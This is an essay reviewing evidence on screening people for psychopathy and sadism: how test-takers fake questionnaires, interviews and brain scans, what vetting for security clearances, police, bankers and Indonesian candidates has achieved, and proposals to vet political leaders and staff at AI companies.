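Psychopathic people can fake questionnaires well. In *Self-Report Measures of Psychopathy*, Kelsey, Rogers and Robinson (2015) studied how well jail detainees with moderate or high psychopathy could make a good impression on three such questionnaires. When they tried to, their average scores fell below those of students and the general public, and the more psychopathic detainees generally lowered their scores more.

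People can lower their scores on psychopathy questionnaires by faking. *How much can people fake on the dark triad?* (Walker, Double and colleagues, 2022) pooled experiments in which participants were told to look good, and found that psychopathy scores fell by 0.40 standard deviations. In the studies that separated the two sides of psychopathy, scores fell by 0.56 standard deviations for the callous side and 0.96 for the impulsive side. Suppose a questionnaire catches 80% of malevolent people when they answer honestly. If they all lowered their scores by 0.40 standard deviations, it would catch about 67%, and if they lowered them by 0.96, about 45%.

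*Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* notes that faking changes the order in which candidates rank as well as their scores. Lowering the cut-off therefore can't fully correct for it, as it could if every candidate faked equally. The detainees' results suggest that the most dangerous candidates may gain the most from faking.

Which traits people hide depends on what they think an employer wants. Dinić and Boskovic (2026), in *Fake Good in the Dark Tetrad*, had 104 people in Serbia answer the same questions twice, once honestly and once as if applying for a job. Dolan (2026) reports in *People hide psychopathy but highlight narcissism when trying to look good* that when they answered as applicants, their psychopathy and sadism scores fell, their Machiavellianism scores stayed the same, and their narcissism scores rose, perhaps because applicants see self-importance as confidence.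 The more Machiavellian participants exaggerated their warmth less than others. If they were trying to stay believable, they might also avoid being caught by the scales that testers use to detect implausibly virtuous answers.

Some test designers try to prevent faking with forced choice, where people pick which of two equally attractive statements describes them better. Drasgow, Chernyshenko and colleagues (2020), in *Development of Dark Tetrad Research Forms for the U.S. Air Force*, compared this format with ordinary questions. On the ordinary questions, people told to fake scored only 0.24 standard deviations lower on sadism than people told to be honest. This is weak evidence that the questions resist faking, because the participants were online workers with no job at stake, and most presumably had little sadism to hide. On the forced-choice version, the fakers scored higher on sadism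 than the honest group. The sadism scale was also too unreliable (0.36, where 1 is perfect) to support a decision about one person. Valone and Meade (2024), in *Can Forced-Choice Response Format Reduce Faking of Socially Aversive Personality Traits?*, built their own forced-choice test and found that it did not reduce faking.

### Reports from acquaintances

A candidate has less control over what other people say about him than over his own answers. *Assessing the dark personality traits with observer reports* (Rico-Bordera, Pineda and colleagues, 2024) combined 24 studies with 7,022 people and compared their own answers with ratings by others. Self-ratings and observer ratings correlated at 0.47 for psychopathy, 0.44 for narcissism and 0.41 for Machiavellianism. For psychopathy and Machiavellianism, agreement was higher when the rater knew the person well. In one study, strangers rated people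 based on Facebook, and the correlations were only 0.09 to 0.18. Only one study covered sadism, so there is almost no evidence about the trait most relevant to deliberately caused suffering.

These figures measure how closely self-reports match acquaintances' ratings, not how accurate either is. If a manipulator hides his traits both from his friends and on the questionnaire, the two ratings will agree but both will be wrong. Most of the participants also had no reason to lie, and in many studies the raters were friends, relatives or partners. *Self- and informant-based comparison of Dark Triad scales in German adults* (2026) adds that researchers usually improvise the acquaintance versions of these scales without evidence that they are valid.

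If acquaintances' ratings correlated at 0.47 with the trait itself, which is a generous assumption, flagging the worst-rated 10% of candidates would catch a little under half of the most malevolent 2%.

Choosing raters more carefully might help. A candidate who nominates his own referees will choose people he has charmed, so the assessor should choose the referees instead. They should include former subordinates, because subordinates rated the psychopathic managers in Babiak's study poorly. Althaus and Baumann also suggest background checks by private investigators, but warn that a malevolent candidate could bribe or manipulate witnesses and that his rivals could invent complaints.

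### Interviews and the Psychopathy Checklist

Interviewers can ask for details and notice contradictions, but a good talker can take advantage of the format. In simulated interviews, Buehl, Melchers and colleagues (2018) found that people scored higher when told to answer as an applicant would. *Individual Difference Variables and the Occurrence and Effectiveness of Faking Behavior* reports more reassuring results. People low in honesty and humility reported more faking, but in the field study, applicants who reported more faking were not significantly more successful.

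The Psychopathy Checklist (PCL-R) also draws on official records. In research studies, trained assessors who score the same person agree closely, at 0.86 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* reports much worse results in practice. Agreement between assessors scoring the same people in Belgian prisons and hospitals was 0.42, and in a study of 558 sex offenders in Texas, about 32% of the variation in scores came from differences between evaluators. But results in practice vary, and *Predicting Institutional Violence* cites field studies with agreement from 0.45 to 0.92.

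Assessors also favour the side that hires them. In American trials over whether to detain sex offenders after their sentences, prosecution experts scored the men about 24 out of 40 on average, while defence experts scored the same men about 18. Lawyers might have produced this gap by choosing experts known to be harsh or lenient. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same case files, and misled them about which side they were working for. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution still tended to give higher scores. The difference reached 0.85 standard deviations, which would put the average prosecution expert above about 80% of the defence experts.

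The experts did not recognise this bias in themselves. Murrie said in Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* that even after seeing how their scores compared, they thought the problem lay with people unlike them, with older experts and newcomers blaming each other.

The effect was stronger for the PCL-R than for a more structured risk test that needs less judgement. Scores for callousness and manipulation depend more on judgement than scores for past behaviour do, and Palo Alto University reports that they are less reliable. Those are also the traits that matter most in a self-controlled person seeking power. A party or government that paid for its own candidate's assessment might get a lenient score without asking for one. It could also commission harsh scores for its opponents, and Althaus and Baumann warn that governments might falsely brand dissidents as psychopaths.

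### Behavioural tasks

Tests can observe what people do instead of asking them to describe themselves. In *Towards the Non-Self-Reported Assessment of the Dark Traits 20 Years Later*, Rico-Bordera, Galán and colleagues (2025) found 189 studies using more than 250 tools that do not rely on self-report, and called for more evidence that the tools are valid. After a brief look at the literature, Althaus and Baumann thought the few objective personality tests had low validity.

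Experiments on cruelty were designed to compare groups and would make poor tests of individuals. More than a quarter of the students in the bug-killing experiment chose to kill. If only 2% of people are malevolent, a test that flagged everyone who made this choice would mostly flag students who aren't malevolent. The test also depends on deception, so it would stop working once candidates had read that a hidden barrier in the coffee grinder protected the bugs. A sadist who wanted to avoid being flagged would choose another task, such as cleaning toilets.

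Long-term behaviour is harder to fake than behaviour during a test. A record of how someone treated subordinates over ten years, when nobody important was watching, is probably better evidence than an hour of laboratory testing, though a powerful person may be able to keep that record secret.

### Speech and text

Politicians and executives leave large amounts of speech and writing, which software can analyse without their cooperation. In *Hungry Like the Wolf* (2013), Jeffrey Hancock and colleagues compared how 14 psychopathic murderers and 38 other murderers described their crimes. The psychopaths used more words expressing cause and effect, such as "because", and talked more about food and money. But these men were describing murders, so the pattern may not appear in political speeches or business writing.

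Language models have made such analysis much easier. Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimate the Big Five traits of 1,000 people from their Facebook posts, and the estimates correlated at 0.29 on average with the users' self-ratings. Aidan Wright and colleagues (2026) got better results using recorded thoughts and diaries. Their language models' ratings matched people's self-ratings about as closely as ratings by friends and relatives do. Both studies measured ordinary traits in people who had little reason to disguise them.

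Detecting malice may be harder, since the models Wu and Shi tested inferred malice less readily than people did. Public text is also easy to manipulate. Speechwriters write much of what leaders say, and anyone can have a chatbot make a message sound compassionate. Private messages written before someone sought power would be better evidence, but collecting them would seriously invade that person's privacy. Text analysis is probably most useful for finding fanatics who openly publish their views, as Hitler did.

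### Brain and physiological measures

Althaus and Baumann hope that brain scans could reveal people who feel pleasure, or no distress, at others' pain. In 2013 Jean Decety and colleagues scanned 121 prisoners. When the most psychopathic men imagined someone else in pain, they showed more activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in pleasure. But the region also responds to surprising or important things, so this activity does not prove that the men enjoyed what they imagined.

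People can also change their brain responses. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) showed films of hands touching, hurting or rejecting one another to 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people. The offenders' brains responded less, but the difference shrank considerably when the researchers told everyone to try to feel what the actors felt. A psychopath who guessed the purpose of the scan might therefore pass by trying to empathize. Giorgio Ganis and colleagues (2011) used brain scans to detect people hiding their date of birth. The scans' accuracy fell from 100% to 33% when participants made tiny finger and toe movements at chosen moments.

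Measurement error would be a problem even with honest participants. Maxwell Elliott and colleagues (2020) pooled 90 experiments that had scanned people's brains more than once during the same task, and found an average reliability of only about 0.40. *Translational Application of a Neuro-Scientific Multi-Modal Approach Into Forensic Psychiatric Evaluation* points out that psychiatry in general has no biomarkers, meaning objective physical signs of a disorder. Brain measures might improve, but at present they can be manipulated and are not accurate enough to judge individuals.

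### Learning from people who were caught

All these methods rely on known examples, most of whom are prisoners or patients. Althaus and Baumann raise this problem for brain scans, and it applies equally to software that analyses speech. A program trained to distinguish prisoners from other people may learn to recognise impulsiveness, drug use or the effects of prison itself. It could then perform very well on other prisoners but miss a callous executive.

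The PCL-R has a similar problem, because it includes items about juvenile delinquency, breaches of release conditions and the variety of a person's crimes. A shorter, 12-item version is more suitable for the general public. *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others* explains that scoring it does not require a criminal record. But assessors still need information that a careful person may have hidden.

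To measure how often a test catches malevolent people who have so far gone undetected, researchers need another way to identify them. They could test thousands of young people anonymously, keep the results sealed and see decades later who had abused power. They could also compare the early writings of leaders later exposed as cruel with those of similar leaders who were not. Both methods would miss people who were never exposed, and the first study might finish after advanced AI arrives.

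### Unaided human judgement

Even a weak test could improve on personal impressions. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whom Watts (2015) quotes, wrote that the typical psychopath seems particularly agreeable at first. *What is malevolence?* reports that some people with strong dark traits say they have fooled even their therapists.

Statesmen have made similar mistakes. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that he had seen hardness and ruthlessness in Hitler's face but still thought he would keep his word. Churchill later said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he did not think he himself was wrong about Stalin. Truman also got the impression that Stalin would stand by his agreements. Althaus and Baumann note that leaders may say such things to strengthen an alliance. That does not explain Chamberlain's statement, because his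 letter was private.

These examples are memorable because the statesmen were wrong, so they don't show how often people misjudge dictators. Churchill had been right about Hitler years earlier. Ideology also affects such judgements. George Bernard Shaw and Jean-Paul Sartre were among many intellectuals who praised authoritarian leaders, though they had far more evidence than a first impression. Althaus and Baumann argue that a trusted test could help by turning private suspicion into common knowledge, since without objective evidence people can dismiss an accusation as slander. But a leader's supporters would have to accept the result, and they might call the test biased instead.

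### Base rates

Even an accurate test would produce many false alarms, because malevolent people are rare. Suppose 1,000 candidates take a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. These figures are optimistic, because they require the average scores of malevolent people and everyone else to be about 2.1 standard deviations apart. At a base rate of 2%, the test would flag 16 of the 20 malevolent candidates, along with 98 of the other 980. The positive predictive value, or the share of flagged candidates who are malevolent, would be 16 ÷ 114, or 14%. The last column shows what would happen if faking cut the sensitivity to 45%.

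| | 2% malevolent | 10% malevolent | 2% malevolent, with faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malevolent candidates | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Flagged rightly | 16 | 80 | 9 |
| Flagged wrongly | 98 | 90 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 47% | 8% |
| Malevolent candidates missed | 4 | 20 | 11 |
| Malevolent share of those cleared | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.2% |

Six out of seven people flagged in the first case would not be malevolent, so it would be unjust to announce that they had failed a test for malevolence. But the result still raises the probability that a flagged person is malevolent from 2% to 14%, which is enough to justify calling their former colleagues. A second test with the same accuracy, given only to the 114 people flagged, would leave about 13 malevolent candidates and 10 others, for a positive predictive value of 57%. This figure holds only if the two tests make independent mistakes. If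 a charming man can fool both the interviewer and his old friends, the second test might add little.

The 10% column also shows why a test is more useful alongside other evidence. If several former employees have described a candidate as cruel, an assessor might reasonably start with a 10% probability that the candidate is malevolent, and a flag would then raise it to close to one half. A negative result should reassure the assessor less than it would without those reports, particularly if the candidate knew how to prepare.

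The weight a weak test deserves also depends on the alternatives. An organisation with hundreds of qualified applicants for one post could reject everyone flagged and still appoint somebody good, although this would be unfair to those flagged wrongly. Removing an elected leader on the same evidence would be much harder to defend. A test could do harm if a pass led people to relax other safeguards, because some of those who passed would be the most skilful liars.

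### Selecting embryos

Althaus and Baumann also consider reducing the number of malevolent people in future generations. Parents using in vitro fertilisation could avoid embryos whose polygenic scores for dark traits are in roughly the top 1%. These scores add up the small effects of many genetic variants. Althaus and Baumann do not advocate genetic enhancement in general, but they argue that if people start using it, especially to produce extraordinarily intelligent children, selecting against sadism and psychopathy would be important.

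Dark traits are partly heritable, but scientists are a long way from predicting them from an embryo's DNA. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that genetic studies of personality are weak even with very large samples. Suppose a genetic score explained 2% of the differences in a trait, and parents chose the lowest-scoring of five embryos. On average, the child would score only about 0.12 standard deviations lower on the trait, and the chance of being in the top 2% would fall from 2% to about 1.5%. Children selected today would also be far too young for the selection to make a difference if advanced AI arrives around 2030.

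The dangers are more serious than the likely benefits. In the twentieth century, governments forcibly sterilised hundreds of thousands of people whom officials considered hereditarily unfit. Althaus and Baumann think that publicly advocating selection against malevolence would be premature. They worry most about a regime that treats rebellion and independence as "antisocial tendencies" and selects against them. Its subjects might be gentler, but they would be less likely to refuse a cruel ruler's orders.

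## What existing vetting systems have achieved

Governments and regulators screen people for jobs in which they could do great harm. They mostly look for disloyalty, addiction, debt and mental illness rather than cruelty, and they seldom measure whether the screening works.

### Security clearances

About four million people hold US government security clearances. Applicants declare their jobs, debts, arrests and foreign contacts, and investigators check the answers against official records. Althaus and Baumann report that for a top-secret clearance, investigators also interview neighbours, colleagues and former spouses, review psychiatric records and sometimes use a polygraph. Althaus and Baumann see this as a sign that people will accept intrusive vetting when the stakes are high.

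Officials judge each case against 13 guidelines, most of them about loyalty, foreign ties, money, drugs and crime. The guideline on psychological conditions comes closest to covering the dark traits, because it lists manipulative, deceitful and exploitative behaviour as grounds for concern. Most agencies refuse no more than a few per cent of applicants. People with obvious problems may not apply, so the low refusal rate doesn't prove that the agencies are lax.

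Several people who did enormous damage held security clearances for years. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985 and passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. The Soviets executed at least ten of the agents he betrayed. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow on and off for two decades while working for the FBI, which never gave him a polygraph test. His brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, reported suspicions about him in 1990, but the bureau did not follow up.

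Most known American spies seem to have started spying only after they were cleared, often because of debt or resentment, so initial vetting could not have caught them. Dark traits are fairly stable, so they should be easier to detect at that stage than a future betrayal is to predict.

Two other cases are closer to malevolence. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army scientist, posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before any trial. An expert panel reported in 2011 that his psychiatric history should have barred him from working with anthrax, and that the people assessing him could have obtained the records but did not. Aaron Alexis, a navy contractor with a clearance, shot 12 people dead at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013. Weeks earlier he had told police he was hearing voices, and the police had informed the navy.

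In both cases nobody acted on the warning signs, which suggests that better use of existing information might help more than a new test. But hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were, and nobody has counted how many cleared people had similar records and never hurt anyone.

### Polygraph screening

A polygraph records changes in heart rate, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions. In 1988 Congress banned most private employers from using it to screen staff. Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002) cites Senate testimony that, before the ban, about 400,000 workers a year suffered adverse consequences after wrongly failing the test. Congress exempted government agencies, and by 2002 the CIA and FBI had tested at least 40,000 applicants and employees. At that time 62% of police departments required applicants to take the test, up from 19% in 1964.

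The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) assessed whether polygraph screening could find spies. The council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and assumed a test more accurate than it thought likely in practice. An agency can choose how suspicious a result must be to count as a failure, and the table shows two possible thresholds.

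| | Set to catch most spies | Set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

With the first setting, only one in 200 employees who fail the polygraph is a spy. The National Research Council pointed out that the agency must then either damage the careers of many loyal employees or pay for long investigations to find the few real threats. With the second setting, the agency accuses few innocent people but clears eight of the ten spies. The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening employees.

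Supporters reply that the test leads some applicants to confess to crimes because they think the machine will expose them, and that it may deter others from applying. Both effects are plausible, but they depend on people believing in the test, and a well-informed candidate would have less reason to. Agencies have been slow to give it up. Congress told the Department of Energy, which is responsible for the nuclear weapons laboratories, to revise its programme in light of the council's findings. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed both expanding the programme and ending the screening of applicants and employees among the options.

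David Raskin and Robert Hare (1978) found that polygraph examiners detected psychopaths' lies as easily as other prisoners' lies, contrary to the common assumption that psychopaths can beat the test because they feel no guilt. They tested 48 prisoners, half of them psychopaths, and the examiners asked about a mock theft that some of the prisoners had taken part in. An examiner screening a future leader has no particular act to ask about, and would have to ask much vaguer questions, such as "Do you enjoy cruelty?"

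### People who handle nuclear weapons

Since the 1960s the US armed forces have run a Personnel Reliability Program for everyone who guards, maintains or could launch nuclear weapons. A commander interviews each person and reviews their medical and security records. After that, supervisors and colleagues must report drinking, drug use, money trouble or odd behaviour. The physician Herbert Abrams found that the military removed roughly 3% to 5% of the people in the programme each year during the late 1970s and the 1980s, often for drug or alcohol abuse.

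The programme did not require a psychological test. The Department of Energy's equivalent does include a regular psychological assessment, but it too mainly screens for illness, addiction and unreliability, so a sadistic person without those problems could probably pass both programmes.

Nobody has set off an American nuclear weapon without authority, but the programme is not the only reason. The weapons have coded locks, and at least two people must be present whenever anyone works on one, so a single malevolent officer could do little even if he passed every check. The continuous reporting also has gaps. In 2014 the Air Force discovered that dozens of missile officers at a base in Montana had cheated, or known of cheating, on proficiency tests. It learned this through a separate drug investigation, not from reports by their colleagues.

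### Police recruits

Most large American police departments send recruits to a psychologist, who interviews them and usually gives them the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a set of several hundred true-or-false statements originally designed to diagnose psychiatric patients. Departments differ in how many recruits they reject on psychological grounds, and there is no national count.

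Police misconduct is common enough for researchers to study, so there is better evidence on vetting police recruits than on vetting for espionage or nuclear weapons work. Jorge Varela and colleagues (2004) combined 78 studies and found that personality tests predicted officers' later performance only modestly. If test scores correlated at 0.2 with misconduct, rejecting the worst-scoring 10% of recruits would remove only about a fifth of the worst 2% of future officers, twice as many as rejecting 10% at random.

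These correlations may understate the tests' value. Departments don't hire the applicants who do worst, so researchers never learn how those people would have behaved, and the link between scores and behavior looks weaker among those who were hired.

Past behaviour may be a better guide to later misconduct. James Fyfe and Robert Kane (2006) compared 1,543 New York officers who lost their jobs for misconduct between 1975 and 1996 with police academy classmates who did not. The officers who lost their jobs were more likely to have been arrested before joining or to have had trouble in earlier jobs. The comparison with classmates makes this one of the more informative studies of vetting. However, many lost their jobs over drugs, theft or off-duty offences, so the findings may not apply to brutality.

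### Senior bankers

In Britain, a bank cannot appoint a chief executive or chair until regulators accept that the person is "fit and proper". The regulators consider the candidate's honesty, reputation, competence and personal finances, and the bank must collect references covering the past six years. Regulators rarely refuse anyone formally, because a bank will usually withdraw a candidate who seems likely to fail, so the number of refusals understates the effect of the process.

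An earlier version of this system approved Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little banking experience, to chair the Co-operative Bank in 2010. By 2013 the bank was £1.5 billion short of capital. Flowers told members of parliament that it had £3 billion in assets, when the true figure was £47 billion. A system that could miss incompetence on this scale would be unlikely to detect well-hidden callousness.

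The power to punish bankers after their appointment may matter more. Regulators approved Jes Staley as chief executive of Barclays in 2015 and fined him in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower, but let him stay. He had already left the bank by 2023, when they decided to ban him from senior posts for misleading them about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025. The Dutch central bank tries to act earlier by sending psychologists to watch boards make decisions, so they can see how a domineering chief executive treats colleagues.

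### Rare disasters and exempt leaders

Apart from the police studies, almost no evidence compares people who passed vetting with similar people who were never vetted. Disasters are also so rare that their absence is only weak evidence that vetting works. Suppose an insider would cause a catastrophe about once every 20 years without screening, and effective screening would halve that rate. The chance of 20 years without a catastrophe would be 61% if the screening worked and 37% if it did nothing.

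Vetting also tends to exempt top leaders. An American president needs no security clearance and takes no psychological test, yet can order a nuclear strike. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him. Leaders can also override vetting decisions about other people. The New York Times reported in 2019 that Donald Trump had ordered a top-secret clearance for his son-in-law, Jared Kushner, despite officials' concerns.

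Medical reports that leaders publish voluntarily can be false. François Mitterrand promised the French regular health bulletins when he became president in 1981. Within months, doctors found that he had cancer, but the bulletins concealed it for more than a decade.

### Indonesia's examinations of candidates

Indonesia is an exception because it examines presidential candidates' mental as well as physical health. The country's election commission, KPU, set out the procedure for that year's election in *The Decree of the National Election Commission Number 31 of 2004* (2004). Candidates spent about seven hours in an army hospital, including 90 minutes on the MMPI personality test and an hour with a psychiatrist. Psychosis, serious neurosis, intellectual disability and what the English translation calls "personality complex" each disqualified a candidate. The candidate and the commission both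 received the result, and nobody could challenge it with a second opinion.

The best-known person to fail the examination, Abdurrahman Wahid, who had been president until 2001, failed on physical grounds. He had suffered strokes and was nearly blind, and the rules excluded anyone who, even with glasses, could not see at six metres what a normal eye sees at 18. Two of the country's highest courts rejected his challenges to the health requirement, according to Agence France-Presse's *Gus Dur loses appeal against health ruling* (2004). VOA's *Indonesia's Wahid Files Lawsuit Over Election Disqualification* (2004) reported that after failing he sued the commission, the health ministry and the doctors' association for nearly $110 million. There is no sign that the examination has ever kept out a cruel candidate.

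Voters learn little from the medical exams that Indonesia's presidential and vice-presidential candidates take. Before the 2019 election, the doctors said that at least one candidate had a medical condition within tolerable limits, but they did not say who (Coconuts, *Presidential/VP candidates pass medical exam*). All three pairs of candidates for the 2024 election passed, and the election commission again gave no details (Abdurrahman, 2023, *KPU Declares Running Presidential Candidates Pass Medical Check Up*).

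Candidates for governor, regent (head of a district) and mayor face a longer psychological examination. KPU's *Keputusan Komisi Pemilihan Umum Nomor 1090 Tahun 2024* (2024) allows about four and a half hours for psychiatric interviews, the MMPI and tests of intelligence and personality. The examiners may not be party members or a candidate's own doctors. The conditions they look for include personality disorder, but the definition requires unhappiness or impairment, so a ruthless person who is content and successful would not meet it.

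At least one candidate for office has failed a psychological examination. Sartika's *Analisis Putusan Terhadap Pembatalan Calon Kepala Daerah Aceh Tamiang* describes a candidate for regent of Aceh Tamiang, in northern Sumatra. In 2016 a hospital found him psychologically unfit, the local election supervisors ordered a new examination, and the same hospital failed him again. An administrative court upheld his exclusion. In January 2017 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling because the examiners had used no clear, measurable standard and had not recorded who examined him or what they found. A psychologist had also testified to finding no mental disorder. The candidate returned to the ballot with about four weeks left to campaign.

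The court did not decide whether he was fit, so the case is not evidence of the test's accuracy or inaccuracy. It does show that judges may reject a psychological verdict if the examiners cannot explain how they reached it. Another candidate, who was running for vice-mayor of Baubau in 2024, left the race after a psychiatrist declared him unfit. But he had asked for that report himself, according to election supervisors quoted in the Indonesian Constitutional Court's *KPU Addresses Substitution of Baubau Vice Mayor Candidate* (2025).

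Politicians have also used test results to attack rivals. The Jakarta Post (2014) reported that a retired general on Joko Widodo's campaign team called the rival candidate, Prabowo Subianto, a psychopath. The general claimed that an old army test had placed Prabowo on the verge of schizophrenia, which is a different condition. Voters could not check the claim, which came from a political opponent. Prabowo passed the official medical examination in 2023 and won the presidency the next year. A medical examination does not consider events such as his 1998 discharge from the army, which followed an inquiry into the kidnapping of democracy activists by soldiers under his command.

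Indonesia has used a psychological test to screen applicants to lead its anti-corruption commission. In 2019, only 40 of about a hundred applicants passed it (Cabinet Secretariat of Indonesia, *40 Pass Psychological Tests of KPK Leaders Selection*). Parliament chose Firli Bahuri from that selection process to chair the commission. In 2023, police named him as a suspect in an extortion case. He denied the allegation and left office.

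### Psychiatry against dissidents

Sartika also describes a standard that the election commission issued in December 2017. It required candidates to live by society's norms, including moral character and good relations with others. The standard is unusual because it assesses character directly. It is also dangerous, because a government can decide that its critics violate society's norms.

Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia", which a patient could have without hallucinations or any obvious loss of reason. Its supposed symptoms included stubbornness and "delusions of reform". The authorities could therefore treat a demand for civil rights as evidence of illness and confine a dissident to a psychiatric hospital indefinitely, without having to prove a crime in open court.

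The case of Pyotr Grigorenko, a Soviet general who defended the rights of the Crimean Tatars, shows how much a psychiatric diagnosis depended on who made it. In 1969 psychiatrists in Tashkent found him sane. The authorities then sent him to the Serbsky Institute in Moscow, where psychiatrists declared him mentally ill, and he was held until 1974. American psychiatrists who examined him after he left the country found no mental illness. Semyon Gluzman, a young psychiatrist in Kyiv, had reached the same conclusion from documents in 1971, and a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and three in exile.

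Foreign psychiatrists eventually pressured their Soviet colleagues, who left the World Psychiatric Association in 1983 when they faced expulsion. Officials who disliked one result could order another examination, so better tests alone would not have prevented the political abuse of psychiatry. Patients needed independent examiners, access to a second opinion and courts willing to release them.

A government can also misuse vetting without psychiatry. In Iran, a council of clerics and jurists decides who may run for president, and judges candidates partly on their piety and loyalty to the Islamic Republic. In 2021 it approved seven of 592 applicants. No other system described here rejects so many people, but the council selects for devotion to the regime's ideology, so it may keep out people who would make the regime less fanatical.

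## Proposals for screening political leaders and AI developers

Althaus and Baumann proposed testing heads of government and chief executives for malevolence before they take up their posts. They think a test could help even if only a few companies or government departments adopted it. No existing test is accurate enough to be the only reason for barring someone, so for now a bad result could at most justify looking more closely at the person's past. The table lists possible arrangements.

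| Person | Who could run the test | What a bad result could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate for national office | A party or an independent panel | No nomination, or publication before the vote |
| Minister or senior official | A government vetting agency | Interviews with former staff before the appointment |
| Employee who can copy or retrain an AI model | The company's security team | Work that does not involve that access |
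| Person who rates a model's answers or writes its rules | The company or its contractor | A second person checks the work |
| Chief executive or controlling shareholder | The board, investors or a regulator | Conditions on the appointment or on voting power |

### Ways to vet politicians

Candidates could publish their test results voluntarily, without a new law. Major-party candidates for the American presidency customarily published their tax returns from the 1970s until 2016, when Donald Trump declined to publish his and still won. Voters learn more from a refusal when fewer other candidates refuse. Suppose 2% of candidates are malevolent and all of them refuse the test. If half of the other candidates also refuse, to protect their privacy, someone who refuses has about a 4% chance of being malevolent. If only a tenth of the others refuse, the chance is 17%. Voluntary publication would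 be least useful against candidates who expect to fake a good result, since they would take the test and publish the result.

Political parties can reject a potential candidate before that person has any power, and without proving anything against them. Some already use psychologists to help assess candidates. Jo Silvester and Christina Dykes (2007) studied 415 people whom a large British party had assessed as possible parliamentary candidates. Among those who stood in the 2005 election, candidates with higher critical thinking scores tended to do better. But the party was assessing the skills of a good candidate, many of which a ruthless person may also have.

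People who want a candidate to win also have reason to keep quiet about what they find. In 2021, George Santos's campaign for the US Congress commissioned a routine study of his weaknesses, which turned up false claims about his education. Some of his advisers quit, but the public did not hear about the findings. The New York Times exposed his invented biography only after he won the 2022 election, and the House of Representatives expelled him a year later.

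Investigative journalists don't need a candidate's cooperation. They can talk to his former subordinates, and readers can judge their evidence for themselves, which they can't do with a test score. But the reporting can come too late, as most of it did with Santos, although a local weekly had questioned his finances before the vote. Althaus and Baumann add that only very strong evidence of past misconduct seems to change partisans' minds. Dictators can also shut down newspapers that investigate them.

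An independent panel would be harder for a party to silence. The Twenty-fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets Congress create a body that, together with the vice-president, can declare a president unable to do the job. In 2020 the congressman Jamie Raskin proposed such a commission, with 17 members drawn from doctors and former senior officials, but Congress did not pass his bill. The amendment deals with inability, so it would not cover a president who is cruel but able to do the job.

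### Legal and democratic objections

American courts would probably reject a compulsory personality test for political candidates. Georgia once required candidates for state office to pass a drug test. In *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down the law 8–1, partly because the state had presented no evidence of a drug problem among its politicians. A personality test is more intrusive than a urine test and much less accurate. The Court has also held that neither Congress nor the states can add to the Constitution's qualifications for members of Congress, and similar reasoning would probably apply to presidential candidates.

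Voters may also knowingly choose a ruthless leader. Publishing test results would let them make that choice, but a panel with a veto could override it. Althaus and Baumann also raise the objection that it is unfair to test people for traits they can't change when one could look at their behaviour. They answer that employers already select for partly innate traits such as intelligence. This reply is more convincing for job applications than for elections, because the right to stand for office does not depend on being the best applicant.

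Psychiatrists also have reasons to be cautious about screening political leaders. In 1964 the magazine *Fact* asked more than 12,000 of them whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for the office. About 2,400 replied, and nearly half of those said no, though hardly any could have examined him. Goldwater sued the magazine and won. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association adopted what became known as the Goldwater rule, which forbids its members to give a professional opinion on a public figure whom they have not examined and who has not authorised them to speak. The rule would therefore permit a test if the candidate takes it and agrees to publish the results, but would forbid psychiatrists to diagnose a candidate from speeches, which is the only kind of assessment available when the candidate refuses to be tested.

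A ruler can turn almost any qualification for office against his opponents. Turkey requires its presidents to have a university degree. In March 2025, Istanbul University annulled the degree of Ekrem İmamoğlu, President Erdoğan's main rival, citing irregularities in a transfer between universities 35 years earlier. Police arrested him the next day on other charges. A hostile government would find it easier to arrange a diagnosis of psychopathy, because character is far harder to verify than a degree. A country would be safest introducing psychopathy tests while its courts are independent, but that is also when it has the least immediate need for them.

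Changing how leaders are chosen would not require testing anyone. The psychologist Steve Taylor (2021), in *How to stop psychopaths and narcissists from winning positions of power*, observes that hereditary rule often gave power to people who lacked the ability or moral sense to use it well, but that power now seems to attract the ruthless. Althaus and Baumann point out that rulers who inherit office or are chosen by lottery are as likely to be malevolent as the general population. If competition for office raises the share who are malevolent from 2% to 13%, a lottery would greatly reduce the number of malevolent leaders, but it would also end any selection for competence.

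### Three groups inside AI companies

The first group consists of employees who can copy or alter a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Companies treat the risk from these employees as a security problem. In May 2025, Anthropic began requiring two people to authorise access to its weights, but it did not claim that its strengthened protections would stop a sophisticated insider. The best-known insider case involves greed rather than malice. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied thousands of pages of confidential material about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese firms, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. A test for sadism would not have identified him, though monitoring file transfers might have caught him sooner.

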